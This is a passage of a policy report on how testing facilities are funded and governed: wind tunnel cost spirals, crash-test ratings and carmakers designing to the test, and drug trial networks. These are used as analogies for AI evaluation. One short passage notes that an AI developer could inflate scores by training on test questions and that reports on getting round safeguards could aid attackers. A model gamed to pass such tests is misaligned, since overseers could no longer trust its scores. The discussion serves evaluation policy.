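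Customers then respond to the new price. In an invented example, a tunnel has fixed costs of $12 million a year, each test adds $0.2 million, and six companies each run one test a year. At full cost, each company pays $2.2 million.

Then one company finishes its project and leaves, for reasons unrelated to price. The other five would pay at most $2.5 million, $3 million, $4 million, $5 million and $7 million for a test.

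| Companies left | Share of fixed costs | Full-cost price | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.4 million | $2.6 million | The company with a limit of $2.5 million |
| 4 | $3 million | $3.2 million | The company with a limit of $3 million |
| 3 | $4 million | $4.2 million | The company with a limit of $4 million |
| 2 | $6 million | $6.2 million | The company with a limit of $5 million |
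| 1 | $12 million | $12.2 million | The last company |

The tunnel closes even though it was worth keeping. Those five companies valued their tests at $21.5 million in total, and running all five tests would have cost $13 million. If the operator had charged only the $0.2 million that each test added to its costs, all five companies would have stayed, but somebody else would have had to pay the remaining $12 million.

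The spiral isn't inevitable. If every company had been willing to pay $2.7 million, the price would have settled at $2.6 million after the first one left. An operator could also average its costs over several years, or charge more to customers that can afford it. The risk of a spiral is highest when a facility has few users, irregular demand and a rule that each year's fees must cover that year's costs. AISI's Zero Energy range has a similar cost structure, since it took far more money to build than it takes to use.

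### What military users pay

Congress took a different approach to the Defense Department's own test ranges. Section 232 of *107th Congress Public Law 314*, passed in 2002, set an objective for the department's main ranges. By the 2006 financial year, central budgets would pay to maintain, operate and modernise them, and military users would pay no more than the direct costs of their own tests. The limit applied only to parts of the Defense Department, not to private companies with their own projects, and it did not cover NASA's tunnels.

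In *Assessment of Alternative Funding Models for Activities in RDECOM*, a RAND study, Warren, Krull and colleagues (2020) later examined what would happen if the Army gave up this system. At the Army's test centres, public money for overheads made up about half the budget of the ranges covered by the law. The researchers estimated that recovering nearly all costs from users would raise prices there by more than 130%, and that a stricter type of full-cost fund would raise them by nearly 200%. They thought either change could cause "death spirals" in demand. These are forecasts based on the centres' actual accounts.

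Warren and colleagues also found drawbacks in the cheaper system. The ranges can't ask customers for extra money to improve equipment in heavy demand, and they have less reason to get rid of equipment nobody needs. The researchers thought making tests completely free would be worse, because users would ask for too many and the centres would have to ration them.

One Army centre, Redstone, falls outside the 2002 law and recovers most of its overheads from customers. Its budget was about $190 million in 2016, so full-cost pricing had clearly not driven its customers away. Warren and colleagues recommended that Redstone and the other ranges all keep their existing charging systems. The case for a subsidy is strongest where a facility must stay ready for rare tests.

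### The Ames closure

The National Full-Scale Aerodynamics Complex, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, has two low-speed tunnels, with test sections measuring 40 by 80 feet and 80 by 120 feet. The smaller tunnel first ran in June 1944 and was later used to test parachutes for the Apollo programme, according to Hicks in *NFAC marks 80th anniversary of 40- by 80-foot tunnel*.

NASA closed the National Full-Scale Aerodynamics Complex in 2003. A fact sheet of the same name from the Air Force's Arnold centre (AEDC) attributes the closure to budget pressures. Full-cost accounting may have added to these pressures, but the public explanation isn't detailed enough to show that fees drove users away.

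Helicopter makers had the most to lose. The complex mainly tests large or full-size rotorcraft and aircraft that take off vertically under engine power, though it also tests parachutes, wind turbines and trucks. A rotor's blades bend and twist as they turn, and a small model reproduces this poorly. An airliner company that lost one tunnel could probably test its scale model in another, but very few tunnels can fit a full-size rotor.

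The American rotorcraft industry protested strongly, FlightGlobal reported, but the closure went ahead and NASA removed the test instruments. The Defense Department also needed the tunnels, having relied on NASA for all of its subsonic wind tunnel testing in the 1990s, so it agreed to take over the complex and spend $5 million in the first year on modernising and reopening it.

In 2006 the Air Force signed a 25-year lease on the complex. NASA remained the owner, and the Arnold centre became the operator. White and Roake's *National Full-Scale Aerodynamics Complex set to reopen* values the lease at $2 million to $4 million a year. The complex was not fully operational until early 2008, so the country went nearly five years without its full capacity for these tests.

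Even a facility with a secure sponsor can become unavailable for a while, which leaves users without an alternative if it is the only one of its kind. According to Aerospace America, an accident in June 2017 destroyed the fan blades on one of the complex's six drive motors and put the tunnels out of action for a year.

The tunnels reopened because the military needed them, and makers of trucks and wind turbines also benefited. The complex probably would not have reopened for those manufacturers alone. A closure therefore does the most harm to tests that need unusual equipment and have no sponsor with a large budget, however useful the results might be to the public.

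### Simulation and other causes of falling demand

Engineers also booked fewer hours for reasons other than price. Computers can now simulate airflow well enough to replace some tunnel tests. Godofsky (2015), in *Constraints on Wind Tunnel Testing Frustrate Engineers*, reported from a conference panel that budget cuts and simulation had made tunnel tests seem a luxury. Demand also falls whenever manufacturers have few new aircraft in development. If these were the main causes, lower prices would have filled few of the empty hours.

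RAND accepted in 2004 that simulation had reduced the need for some tests, but found the software unreliable for separated flow, where air breaks away from a surface, as it does over a stalling wing. Those conditions govern most of the critical points in an aircraft's design. RAND expected that simulation would take decades to replace tunnels completely, and that checking it along the way would require many precise tunnel experiments. This judgement is now two decades old and a poor guide to what simulation can do in 2026, but it is more useful for understanding the period when NASA was deciding what to close.

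Simulation and full-cost pricing also reinforce each other. Engineers move the easy tests to a computer first, so the difficult tests that remain have to cover the tunnel's fixed costs. If simulation had halved the hours in the low-speed tunnel proposed in 1994, a full-cost price that included construction would have risen by about 65% for the users who still had no alternative, while a price based only on operating costs would have stayed at $5,000 an hour.

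The best way to separate the two causes would be to compare similar tunnels before and after a price change, but no clear comparison exists. The Ames complex offers a partial test, because simulation was already common when it closed and the Defense Department still chose to pay to reopen it. At least for full-size rotors, the tunnel's low income had been a bad measure of whether anyone needed it.

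## Crash tests: who pays, who picks the car and what is left out

Crash test ratings are meant to be published, whereas a company that tested its own aircraft in a NASA wind tunnel owned the results. Three well-known operators crash new cars and tell buyers how well each car protects people, and each operator is funded differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US government's road safety agency, uses public funds. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit with a test centre in Virginia. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, is a non-profit whose members include governments, motoring clubs, insurers and consumer groups.

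Their ratings go well beyond the law. A car built only to the legal minimum would earn the equivalent of one star out of five in Europe, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*

### Who chooses, buys and pays

| | NHTSA | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model | NHTSA, mainly by sales | IIHS, mainly by sales | Members, or the maker |
| Who supplies the car | NHTSA buys it from a dealer | IIHS buys it from a dealer | Euro NCAP buys it anonymously or picks it at the factory |
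| Who pays for the test | The government | Insurers | Whoever nominated the model |
| Can a maker request a test? | Yes | Yes, but it pays for the car | Yes, but it pays for everything |
| What the operator publishes | Ratings, procedures and test reports | Ratings and summary measurements | Ratings and test protocols |

NHTSA said in 2004 that it buys cars from dealers so that its ratings describe what customers get. For the 2025 model year, it chose 37 models to test. Their ratings, together with older ratings for cars that had not changed much, covered about 87% of new vehicles.

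Makers can also ask NHTSA to test a new or redesigned car early, though it is unclear who pays for these tests. In a 2008 decision, NHTSA refused to let makers run the tests themselves because it feared that a maker could crash several cars and report only the best result.

NHTSA is less strict about driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking. It gives a model credit if the maker attests that the system passes, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), and for 2025 it planned to check only five vehicles itself. The 2008 objection still applies, because a maker could repeat a braking test as easily as a crash test until the vehicle passed.

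The agency's new pedestrian ratings also depend on what makers submit. In 2008 NHTSA thought such ratings premature. It adopted them in 2024 for the 2026 model year, then postponed them by a year when the car industry's trade body complained that the test procedures were not ready. NHTSA accepted that the procedures were late. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced in September 2026 that 102 models from 10 makers had passed, but not how many had failed. Each model's page does list its result as passed, failed, pending or "not submitted". The "not submitted" label costs almost nothing and stops a maker from hiding that it did not submit a model.

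IIHS favours the best-selling midsize cars and SUVs and usually skips expensive niche models and anything over 5,000 pounds, PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reports. A maker can nominate a model. If the test was not already scheduled, the maker reimburses IIHS for the car, according to IIHS's *About our tests*.

IIHS also accepts carmakers' own test data, including video and the readings from the dummies' sensors. It keeps only summary figures for publication and destroys the rest once it has settled the rating. Carmakers may share more on those terms, but nobody can later check the rating against the full data.

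Euro NCAP relies most openly on carmakers' money. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* states that each member sponsors at least one model a year, that carmakers can sponsor their own models, and that the process is the same in both cases. A sponsor pays for the tests, the assessment and the publication of the result, and one assessment can use up to four cars.

A carmaker that pays for a test still has little control over the result. Euro NCAP buys the cars anonymously, or takes early production cars at random from the factory if the model is not yet on sale, according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?* Independent laboratories then crash them. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, the result must be published within six months of the first customers receiving their cars. If a model is still unrated six months after the first registrations,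 a member can sponsor it. The clearinghouse proposed for AI evaluators would similarly let a company pay for a test without choosing who does it.

### India's volunteers

India's voluntary programme, Bharat NCAP, started in October 2023 and leaves more to the manufacturer. Bharat NCAP's *BNCAP Procedure* (2024) sets out how manufacturers and importers get their vehicles tested and rated from zero to five stars. The Hindu reported that the government put the cost of a test at 6 million rupees, about $70,000 at the time, compared with 25 million rupees abroad. By March 2025, 14 models had ratings, according to an answer in India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025).

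With the cheaper test, more makers can take part, but a maker will naturally start with the cars it expects to do well. When the programme began, a Hyundai executive told Autocar Professional that the company's new Exter would get a good rating, before anyone had crashed one for the programme (*Bharat NCAP crash safety regime for new cars kicks off in India*). Buyers can trust a five-star result, but they learn nothing from it about the cars that makers did not submit. An unrated car may be dangerous, or its maker may simply not have bothered to have it tested.

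India's testers may also be able to take cars straight from showrooms, according to the car-buying site CarLelo, though it is unclear how often they do. If they used that power on popular cars whose makers had not volunteered, the programme would work more like Euro NCAP.

### The small-overlap test

Ratings can change cars quickly. IIHS began crash tests in 1995 with a frontal test that hits 40% of the car's width. About half of vehicles did badly in it at first, and virtually all have earned good ratings in it since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

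In 2012 IIHS added a harder crash test, the small-overlap test. A car traveling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only a quarter of its width, as it might if its front corner struck a tree or a pole. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because many cars carry only a driver. Thirteen makers had altered the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

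IIHS researchers wanted to know whether passengers had benefited too, so they took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results. "Intrusion" is how far the crushed structure pushed into the cabin.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
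| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

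Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers took off the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side. Neither a buyer nor an engineer could have found the passenger-side weakness without crashing the car.

Two innocent causes may explain some of the differences, but not one of 13 inches. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests, and the mountings for the pedals and steering wheel brace the driver's side of any car.

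A second check makes the case much stronger. IIHS also crashed a RAV4 and a CR-V on the passenger's side in the older 40% test, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test too, with the driver on the right, so a maker with one design for the world market has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, normally on the driver's side, and the RAV4 protected only that side in it. Two cars are a small sample, but the pattern is hard to explain unless makers design to the test.

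Fixing the driver's side first was not cheating, since IIHS had encouraged it if it let makers improve more vehicles sooner, and the drivers of those cars were safer. A published test gives a maker a clear target and a reward for reaching it, but no reward for anything the test doesn't measure.

In 2008, when NHTSA was deciding how to combine scores from different seats, General Motors wanted the driver's result to count for more, since a car always has a driver. NHTSA gave the driver and front passenger equal weight in its frontal rating, because it thought carmakers would otherwise have less reason to fit the best equipment for everyone.

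IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the midsize cars in the first batch had a poor or marginal structure, and the most urgent remaining problem was head protection from airbags and belts. IIHS made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its top award for 2018. In April 2018, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* reported that five of seven small SUVs had earned a good rating, compared with one of seven two years earlier. The two groups were not the same cars, so the figures don't measure how much any one model improved. Still, carmakers had known since June 2016 that a rating was likely, so they had time to prepare.

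### Injuries to women

The same incentive applies to the people a test represents. NHTSA's early dummies, in the 1970s, represented a midsize man, and engineers scaled that design down for a small woman and up for a large man. The female dummy in use today is smaller than about 95% of women. It is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025).

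NHTSA's ratings use a dummy that represents a small woman, but none that represents a woman of average size. In the current frontal test, the small female dummy sits in the front passenger seat, and an average-size male dummy is in the driver's seat. The female dummy sits in the back when a barrier hits the side of the car, and is in the driver's seat only in the test against a pole. IIHS also uses an average-size male dummy in its frontal tests.

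Women's added risk in a crash depends on how it is measured and on the age of the car. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) summarizes the agency's main findings. A 2013 study found that women were 17% more likely than men to die in similar crashes, but it mostly covered older cars. A later study put the gap for front-seat occupants at 18.3% in models from 1960 to 2009 and 6.3% in models from 2010 to 2020. Modern belts and airbags therefore seem to have helped women a great deal, even though makers developed them largely with male dummies.

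The gap between women and men has been more persistent for injuries than for deaths. In frontal crashes, NHTSA found that women had significantly higher odds of most moderate or worse injuries, especially to the legs. It found no significant difference for most serious injuries, or for most injuries in side and rear crashes. NHTSA also reports that women had a significantly higher risk in 39 of 150 statistical models (26%). If the sexes had faced equal risk, chance alone would have produced about eight significant results in either direction. *Modern female crash dummies can improve safety for women, experts say* (McMichael, Sweeney and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study that found a much larger gap, with women 73% more likely than men to be seriously injured. That figure is about injuries, so it does not contradict the 6.3% for deaths, but it is harder to reconcile with NHTSA's injury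 results.

The dummies were badly suited to detecting the injuries women suffer most. In 2023 they had no lower-leg sensors, according to Carrier Management (2023). NHTSA had known for decades that women faced a greater risk, but GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023), from Congress's audit office, found that the agency had no comprehensive plan for getting better information from dummies.

Crash tests that use only a male dummy can miss how well a seat protects women from whiplash. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) describes tests at 16 km/h on seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, which had differed significantly in how well they protected women and men in real crashes. The tests used one dummy the size of an average man and one the size of an average woman, and found that neither dummy's results could substitute for the other's. The study covered only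 two seats, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### A better dummy, still waiting

NHTSA plans to replace the small female dummy with the THOR-05F. The new dummy's shape and its movement in a crash are based on data from women, and it can measure forces on the lower legs. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) says that NHTSA and the dummy maker Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018.

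The prototype dummies survived six full crashes in the front seat, but simulated crashes in the back seat damaged the chest and broke sensors. NHTSA redesigned the chest, then analysed more than 570 further tests to check whether different copies of the dummy gave the same readings, and found no problems. This part of the delay was justified, because a car's rating shouldn't depend on which copy of the dummy was used.

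In November 2025 NHTSA released the dummy's design, so carmakers can now buy the dummy and learn from it. The agency can't use the dummy in ratings until it issues a final rule, and NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that this was not expected before 2027 or 2028. NHTSA still has to finish the limits that separate a safe reading from a dangerous one, write the seating instructions and crash a range of cars with the dummy inside. The matching dummy for side impacts is further behind. Its pelvic bones did not stay in place in early tests, and its ribs have needed two redesigns.

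The THOR-05F still represents a very small woman. NHTSA is supporting a computer model of an average-size woman and studying whether it also needs a physical dummy of that size. IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* argues that a new dummy will not automatically make cars safer for women, and that testers should use other tools to study more kinds of bodies and crashes. Its point about the limits of dummies is fair, but it is a weak reason to delay using the new dummy, because carmakers respond to ratings and the ratings still use the old one.

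### How independent insurers make IIHS

IIHS is funded by insurers, which don't sell cars and pay when people get hurt in them. It can therefore give a popular model a poor rating without losing its income, whereas a tester that depended on fees from carmakers might hesitate. The small-overlap study supports this argument, because IIHS publicly exposed weaknesses in six cars it had rated good, even though its own decision to test only one side was part of the cause.

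Crash tests that are independent of carmakers can still reflect insurers' interests. IIHS (2025) says it began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains and strains are the most common injuries in US car insurance claims. The public also benefited, since neck injury rates in rear crashes are 15% lower in vehicles with good head restraint ratings than in those with poor ones.

The two interests could conflict over injuries that are rare but severe. Suppose, using invented figures, that one fault causes 10,000 neck sprains a year, each costing insurers $10,000, and another causes 50 deaths, each costing them $1 million. The sprains cost insurers $100 million and the deaths $50 million, so a tester that considered only claims would start with the sprains. Most people would probably start with the deaths. Car insurers also pay only part of the cost of a crash, and health insurers, taxpayers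 and families bear much of the rest.

IIHS and NHTSA both choose cars mainly by sales. There is no clear example of IIHS dropping a useful test because insurers had nothing to gain, and public money has not prevented gaps in what NHTSA tests. When members of the public asked NHTSA in 2025 for information on crashes in which a car slides under a large truck, it replied that such crashes are rare and that its ratings concentrate on frequent ones (*Vehicle Information for the General Public*, 2025). Yet by NHTSA's own figures, large trucks made up 3.9% of the vehicles in injury crashes in 2022 and 9.6% of those in fatal crashes.

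The neglect of women is also hard to blame on any one source of funding. Both IIHS, which insurers fund, and NHTSA, a government agency, relied on a dummy modelled on the average man in frontal tests. Insurers had the most reason to study whiplash, but it was treated the same way. Svensson notes that both official and consumer tests use an average man to represent all adults. Insurance claims helped decide which injury to test, but the dummy was one of the tools that all the testers shared and nobody had hurried to replace.

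### Why full publication is easier for cars

A crash tester can publish a bad result partly because it does not need the maker's goodwill to get next year's model, which it can buy from a dealer. The rating gives away few secrets, since rivals can buy the same car and take it apart. Car buyers can use the rating at once, and knowing that a car's passenger side is weak is of little use to criminals.

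Anyone testing an unreleased AI model needs the developer's goodwill to get access to that model and the next one. If the developer changes the model after the test, the published score describes a version nobody will use. A report on how to get round a safeguard could also help attackers before the developer has fixed the weakness. Waiting until the model is released solves only some of these problems, because hacking tests need a version without safeguards, which is not on general sale.

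An AI test is also harder to publish than a crash test. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* confirms that carmakers can read its protocols in advance. Carmakers still have to build a stronger car to do well, even if they strengthen only one side of it. An AI developer could do well by training its model on the questions, which is one reason NIST withholds its platform's test data.

Euro NCAP's handling of cars not yet on sale suggests a compromise. It can start testing before the launch but must publish the result within six months of the first deliveries. An AI institute could keep its findings private until a model's release, then publish them by a fixed date without the details that would help an attacker. Its deadline would need to be much shorter than six months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so under Euro NCAP's rule a report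 on Mythos 5 could have come out after both successors.

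## Drug trial networks: how public and company priorities are combined

Unlike a crash tester, which can buy the car it wants to test, a public body that wants to test a drug not yet on sale depends on the drug's maker, much as AISI depends on developers. In medicine, though, the maker also needs access to patients from the public side.

A trial network is a standing group of hospitals with research staff and shared procedures. It can test one treatment after another without setting up a new organisation each time. Its capacity is limited because only some patients have the right disease at the right stage, and staff can enrol and follow only so many of them. If a trial of one drug uses up this capacity, another drug may have to wait.

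The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) funds one such network, the National Clinical Trials Network, which it formed in March 2014 from its older "cooperative groups" (NCI, *An Overview of NCI's National Clinical Trials Network*, 2020). The network has six groups: four for adults in the United States, one for adults in Canada and one for children. Its aims include studying rare tumours and questions that commercial research does not support well (Mooney, *NCI National Clinical Trials Network (NCTN) Concept for RFA Reissuance*, 2023).

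### From an idea to a trial

Proposals usually come from researchers in the network's groups. They write a "concept", which sets out the scientific background, early data, a hypothesis and a study plan, including its statistics. Under the National Cancer Institute's *Clinical Trial Concept Submission Guidelines*, a steering committee for the disease must review the concept for any large phase 2 trial (which looks for signs that a drug works) or phase 3 trial (which usually compares it with standard treatment). The researchers can develop a full protocol, the trial's detailed plan, only after this review.

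Steering committees at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) meet monthly to evaluate and rank trial concepts. The NCI's *National Clinical Trials Network (NCTN) Steering Committees* lists their members as researchers from the network's groups and related programmes, community cancer doctors, statisticians, patient advocates, NCI staff and up to four other experts, with no seats reserved for drug companies.

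After NCI approves a trial concept, it sends the concept to the company with a form. The company agrees to supply its drug by ticking the approval box, and NCI then tells the researchers to write the protocol. A company therefore has no vote on which trials rank highest, but it can stop a trial of its own drug by declining to supply it.

The National Cancer Institute publishes the model contract for these arrangements, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement for Extramural-PHS Clinical Research*. (NIST has not published CAISI's agreements with AI companies.) Under it, neither side may unreasonably withhold any consent the contract requires. But the company promises drugs only for trials that both sides have approved, so it is uncertain how far this clause limits a refusal. There is no clear figure for how often companies refuse, but they have most reason to when a trial might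 show that a cheaper treatment works just as well.

The company can still run its own trials of the same drug elsewhere. Under the contract, these should not undermine the public trials, for example by competing for the same patients.

### What the company supplies and what it gets

The company supplies the drug for free, along with a placebo if the trial needs one, and shares its safety information. It may also have to pay for laboratory studies attached to the trial if NCI lacks the money. NCI takes legal responsibility for the trial, monitors the hospitals and checks the quality of the data.

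In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. While the trial is running, the company sees how many patients have enrolled and receives reports of serious side effects. It can't see how well the drug is working until the trial is complete and both NCI and the trial's independent monitoring board, if there is one, have approved release of the data. This stops the company from reacting to early results that might be a fluke.

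The National Cancer Institute's *Industry Relationship Guidelines for NCI Clinical Trials Network Groups* also give the network's researchers some protection. The company cannot contact them about a trial without NCI's permission. A company can pay a group extra for a trial, but NCI reviews the draft contract first.

In return, the company gets exclusive use of the data for seeking approval of its drug, as well as rights to inventions. If a hospital discovers a new use for the drug during a trial, the hospital can own the invention but must offer the company a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Therapy Evaluation Program Intellectual Property Option to Collaborators* (2011).

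The rules on publication let the company delay researchers for a limited time:

| What the researchers want to release | What the company may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conference abstract | Review it | 3 business days |
| Paper | Comment, and remove its own confidential information | 30 days, plus 30 more to protect patents or confidential data |
| Data on individual patients, without names | Review the data and use them to seek approval | Usually 6 to 18 months after it receives them, and never more than 36 |

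The company cannot otherwise edit a paper or insist on changes. An unfavourable result can therefore reach a journal about two months after the researchers finish writing it up, though outsiders may wait years for the data they need to check it.

The contract also protects the trials if a company loses interest. Either side can leave with 60 days' notice, but a company that leaves must supply enough of the drug to finish the trials already approved, unless it left for safety reasons. If the company stops developing the drug and nobody takes over within 180 days, NCI can continue the work, and the company must hand over the information needed to manufacture the drug. Lelapa AI, the South African company that tested a language model on Microsoft's credits, had no such protection if Microsoft withdrew the credits.

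When a trial combines drugs from two companies, each company must let the other use the joint data to develop its own drug. This rule makes it easier to run trials that two rivals might never have arranged themselves.

### How ACTIV ranked drugs

The Covid-19 pandemic produced far more candidate drugs than anyone could test properly. On 17 April 2020 the National Institutes of Health, NCI's parent body, announced Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV), a partnership to rank and test them. Its members included 8 government agencies, 20 drug companies and 4 non-profits, according to *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned* (Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes, 2024).

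NIH's *Therapeutics Clinical Working Group* describes the first round, which began with more than 400 candidates from public sources and focused on drugs already approved for other diseases. A first screen removed drugs that were not ready for trials in people or were in short supply. Two reviewers without conflicts of interest then examined each of the remaining 170. The group set aside many drugs that good trials elsewhere were already testing and cut the list to 39.

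At least three reviewers scored each of the 39 drugs on seven criteria: how the drug might work against Covid-19, evidence from patients, evidence from the laboratory, how the body handles it, safety, interactions with other drugs, and supply. Six drugs went forward. In later rounds, anyone could nominate a drug through a website, and the group used different criteria for each type of drug. It added another criterion when the public pressed for tests of widely available drugs with little supporting evidence.

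Company scientists belonged to the group that did the ranking. *Accelerating Coronavirus Disease 2019 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines* (2021), the official account of the process, had a Johnson & Johnson employee as one of its two first authors. She disclosed that ACTIV had independently selected one of the company's drugs. There is no clear evidence that such ties distorted the ranking, and the companies knew things outsiders didn't, such as how much of a drug they could make. Still, ACTIV relied on reviewers to stay out of decisions that affected their employers. NCI's steering committees avoid much of that problem by giving companies no seats.

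ACTIV considered more than 800 drugs and tested 37 of them, alone or in combination, in 11 trials with over 26,000 participants. Several of its leaders later reviewed what had gone wrong and thought three trials would have been enough (Adam, Buchman and colleagues, 2024, *Preparing better*). ACTIV also started too late. By the time it launched its first trials in July 2020, hospitals were already running many others. Most of those were too small to give useful answers, but they took up staff time that ACTIV needed.

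ACTIV could rank drugs but could not decide which trials a hospital joined. Adam and colleagues want one government body to name the priority trials in the next pandemic, and suggest using payments or grant conditions to get hospitals to take part. The last trial ACTIV launched tested cheap existing drugs that patients could take at home, and they say it should have been among the first.

### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

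Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March 2020, four weeks before ACTIV was set up. The University of Oxford coordinated it across 176 National Health Service organisations. Public bodies funded the trial but had no role in analysing the data or deciding whether to publish, according to Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021).

The trial required little work from busy hospitals. A website assigned each patient to a treatment at random, staff filled in a single follow-up form, and the researchers took further information from routine health records. The researchers could drop a treatment or add a new one without starting another trial.

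One of the first treatments RECOVERY tested was dexamethasone, a steroid that calms the immune system. Many guidelines advised against steroids for Covid-19, but in some places up to half of patients were getting them. RECOVERY gave 2,104 patients 6 milligrams of dexamethasone a day for up to 10 days and compared them with 4,321 who received only the usual care. The table shows how many died within 28 days. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with dexamethasone, after adjusting for age.

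| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

On these figures, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. A small trial could easily have missed this variation in effect between groups.

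*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out three weaknesses in the trial: it had no placebo, doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and it grouped together patients who needed very different amounts of oxygen. Knowing the treatment is less likely to bias a count of deaths than a judgement about symptoms. An analysis of seven trials also found fewer deaths among patients given steroids, but more than half of its 1,703 patients came from RECOVERY.

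The researchers announced the result on 16 June (Coombes 2020, *Covid-19*), less than three months after the first patient enrolled and before ACTIV had launched a trial.

### Britain's advisory panel

RECOVERY had already tested dexamethasone when the government set up an advisory panel to choose further drugs. The British Pharmacological Society's *Clinical pharmacologists to advise on national COVID-19 trials* (2020) reported the panel's creation that August.

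Anyone could nominate a drug through an open website. The Department of Health and Social Care described the panel's members as experts with no vested interests, so companies could put forward a drug but not help to judge it. UKRI's *UK COVID-19 Therapeutics Advisory Panel (UK-CTAP)* (2021) reports 228 suggestions, 107 evidence briefs and 33 recommendations. The recommendations went to the scientists leading each trial and to England's Chief Medical Officer, according to UKRI's *UK COVID-19 Therapeutics Advisory Panel*, a public record of the drugs the panel considered.

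The panel was not fully open or free of government influence. In minutes published by UKRI, one drug's name is blacked out for commercial reasons. The minutes also show that a government taskforce asked the panel to rank drugs it had already recommended for RECOVERY.

RECOVERY's speed doesn't prove that keeping companies off the panel works better, because its most famous result, on dexamethasone, came before the panel existed. Britain also had a national health service whose hospitals could all join one trial and already stocked dexamethasone. ACTIV, by contrast, tested many new drugs that it could get only from their makers. RECOVERY worked with companies too, and later tested a new antibody treatment, REGN-COV2.

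### Why no company sponsored dexamethasone

Dexamethasone's patents expired long ago, and many companies sell cheap versions. Suppose ten companies have equal shares of the market and one pays £5 million for a trial. If the trial succeeds, doctors will buy more dexamethasone from all ten, so the company that paid will get about a tenth of the extra sales, at a very low price. Each company does better by waiting for somebody else to pay.

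The lack of a sponsor caused trouble again after the trial. The European Medicines Agency endorsed dexamethasone for Covid-19 on 18 September 2020, using a procedure that needs no application from a company. Gozzo, Longo and colleagues (2020) note in *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* that the agency had never approved a new use for a drug this way. But the endorsement did not change the drug's official label. A manufacturer had to apply for that, and at the time of writing Gozzo and colleagues knew of only one that had, Taw Pharma. Italian doctors could prescribe the drug for Covid-19 in individual cases, but the health service would not cover the cost.

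Remdesivir, a new antiviral from Gilead, had an easier route than dexamethasone. The agency took about as long to review it, but the European Commission then signed a joint purchasing contract to secure supplies. A large World Health Organization trial later found that remdesivir had little or no effect on deaths. The comparison is slightly unfair to the regulators, because dexamethasone was cheap and plentiful, so hospitals didn't need a special contract to get it.

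### Do companies' trials give better results?

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers).

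Company-funded trials may get favorable results more often than publicly funded ones because companies test drugs that are more likely to work. Large trials are expensive, so companies drop weak drugs early, while public funders take on more doubtful questions, as NCI's network is meant to do. This would produce a gap in results even if every trial were run honestly. Companies could also widen the gap by comparing their drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a good one.

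Lundh and colleagues found that company studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment), so sloppy methods are not an obvious cause. But the conclusions of company studies matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Companies picking better drugs to test can't easily explain this mismatch, because a good drug gives a company no reason to claim more than its data show. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that sponsors influence how researchers describe a result as well as which drugs they test.

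### Who can block a paper

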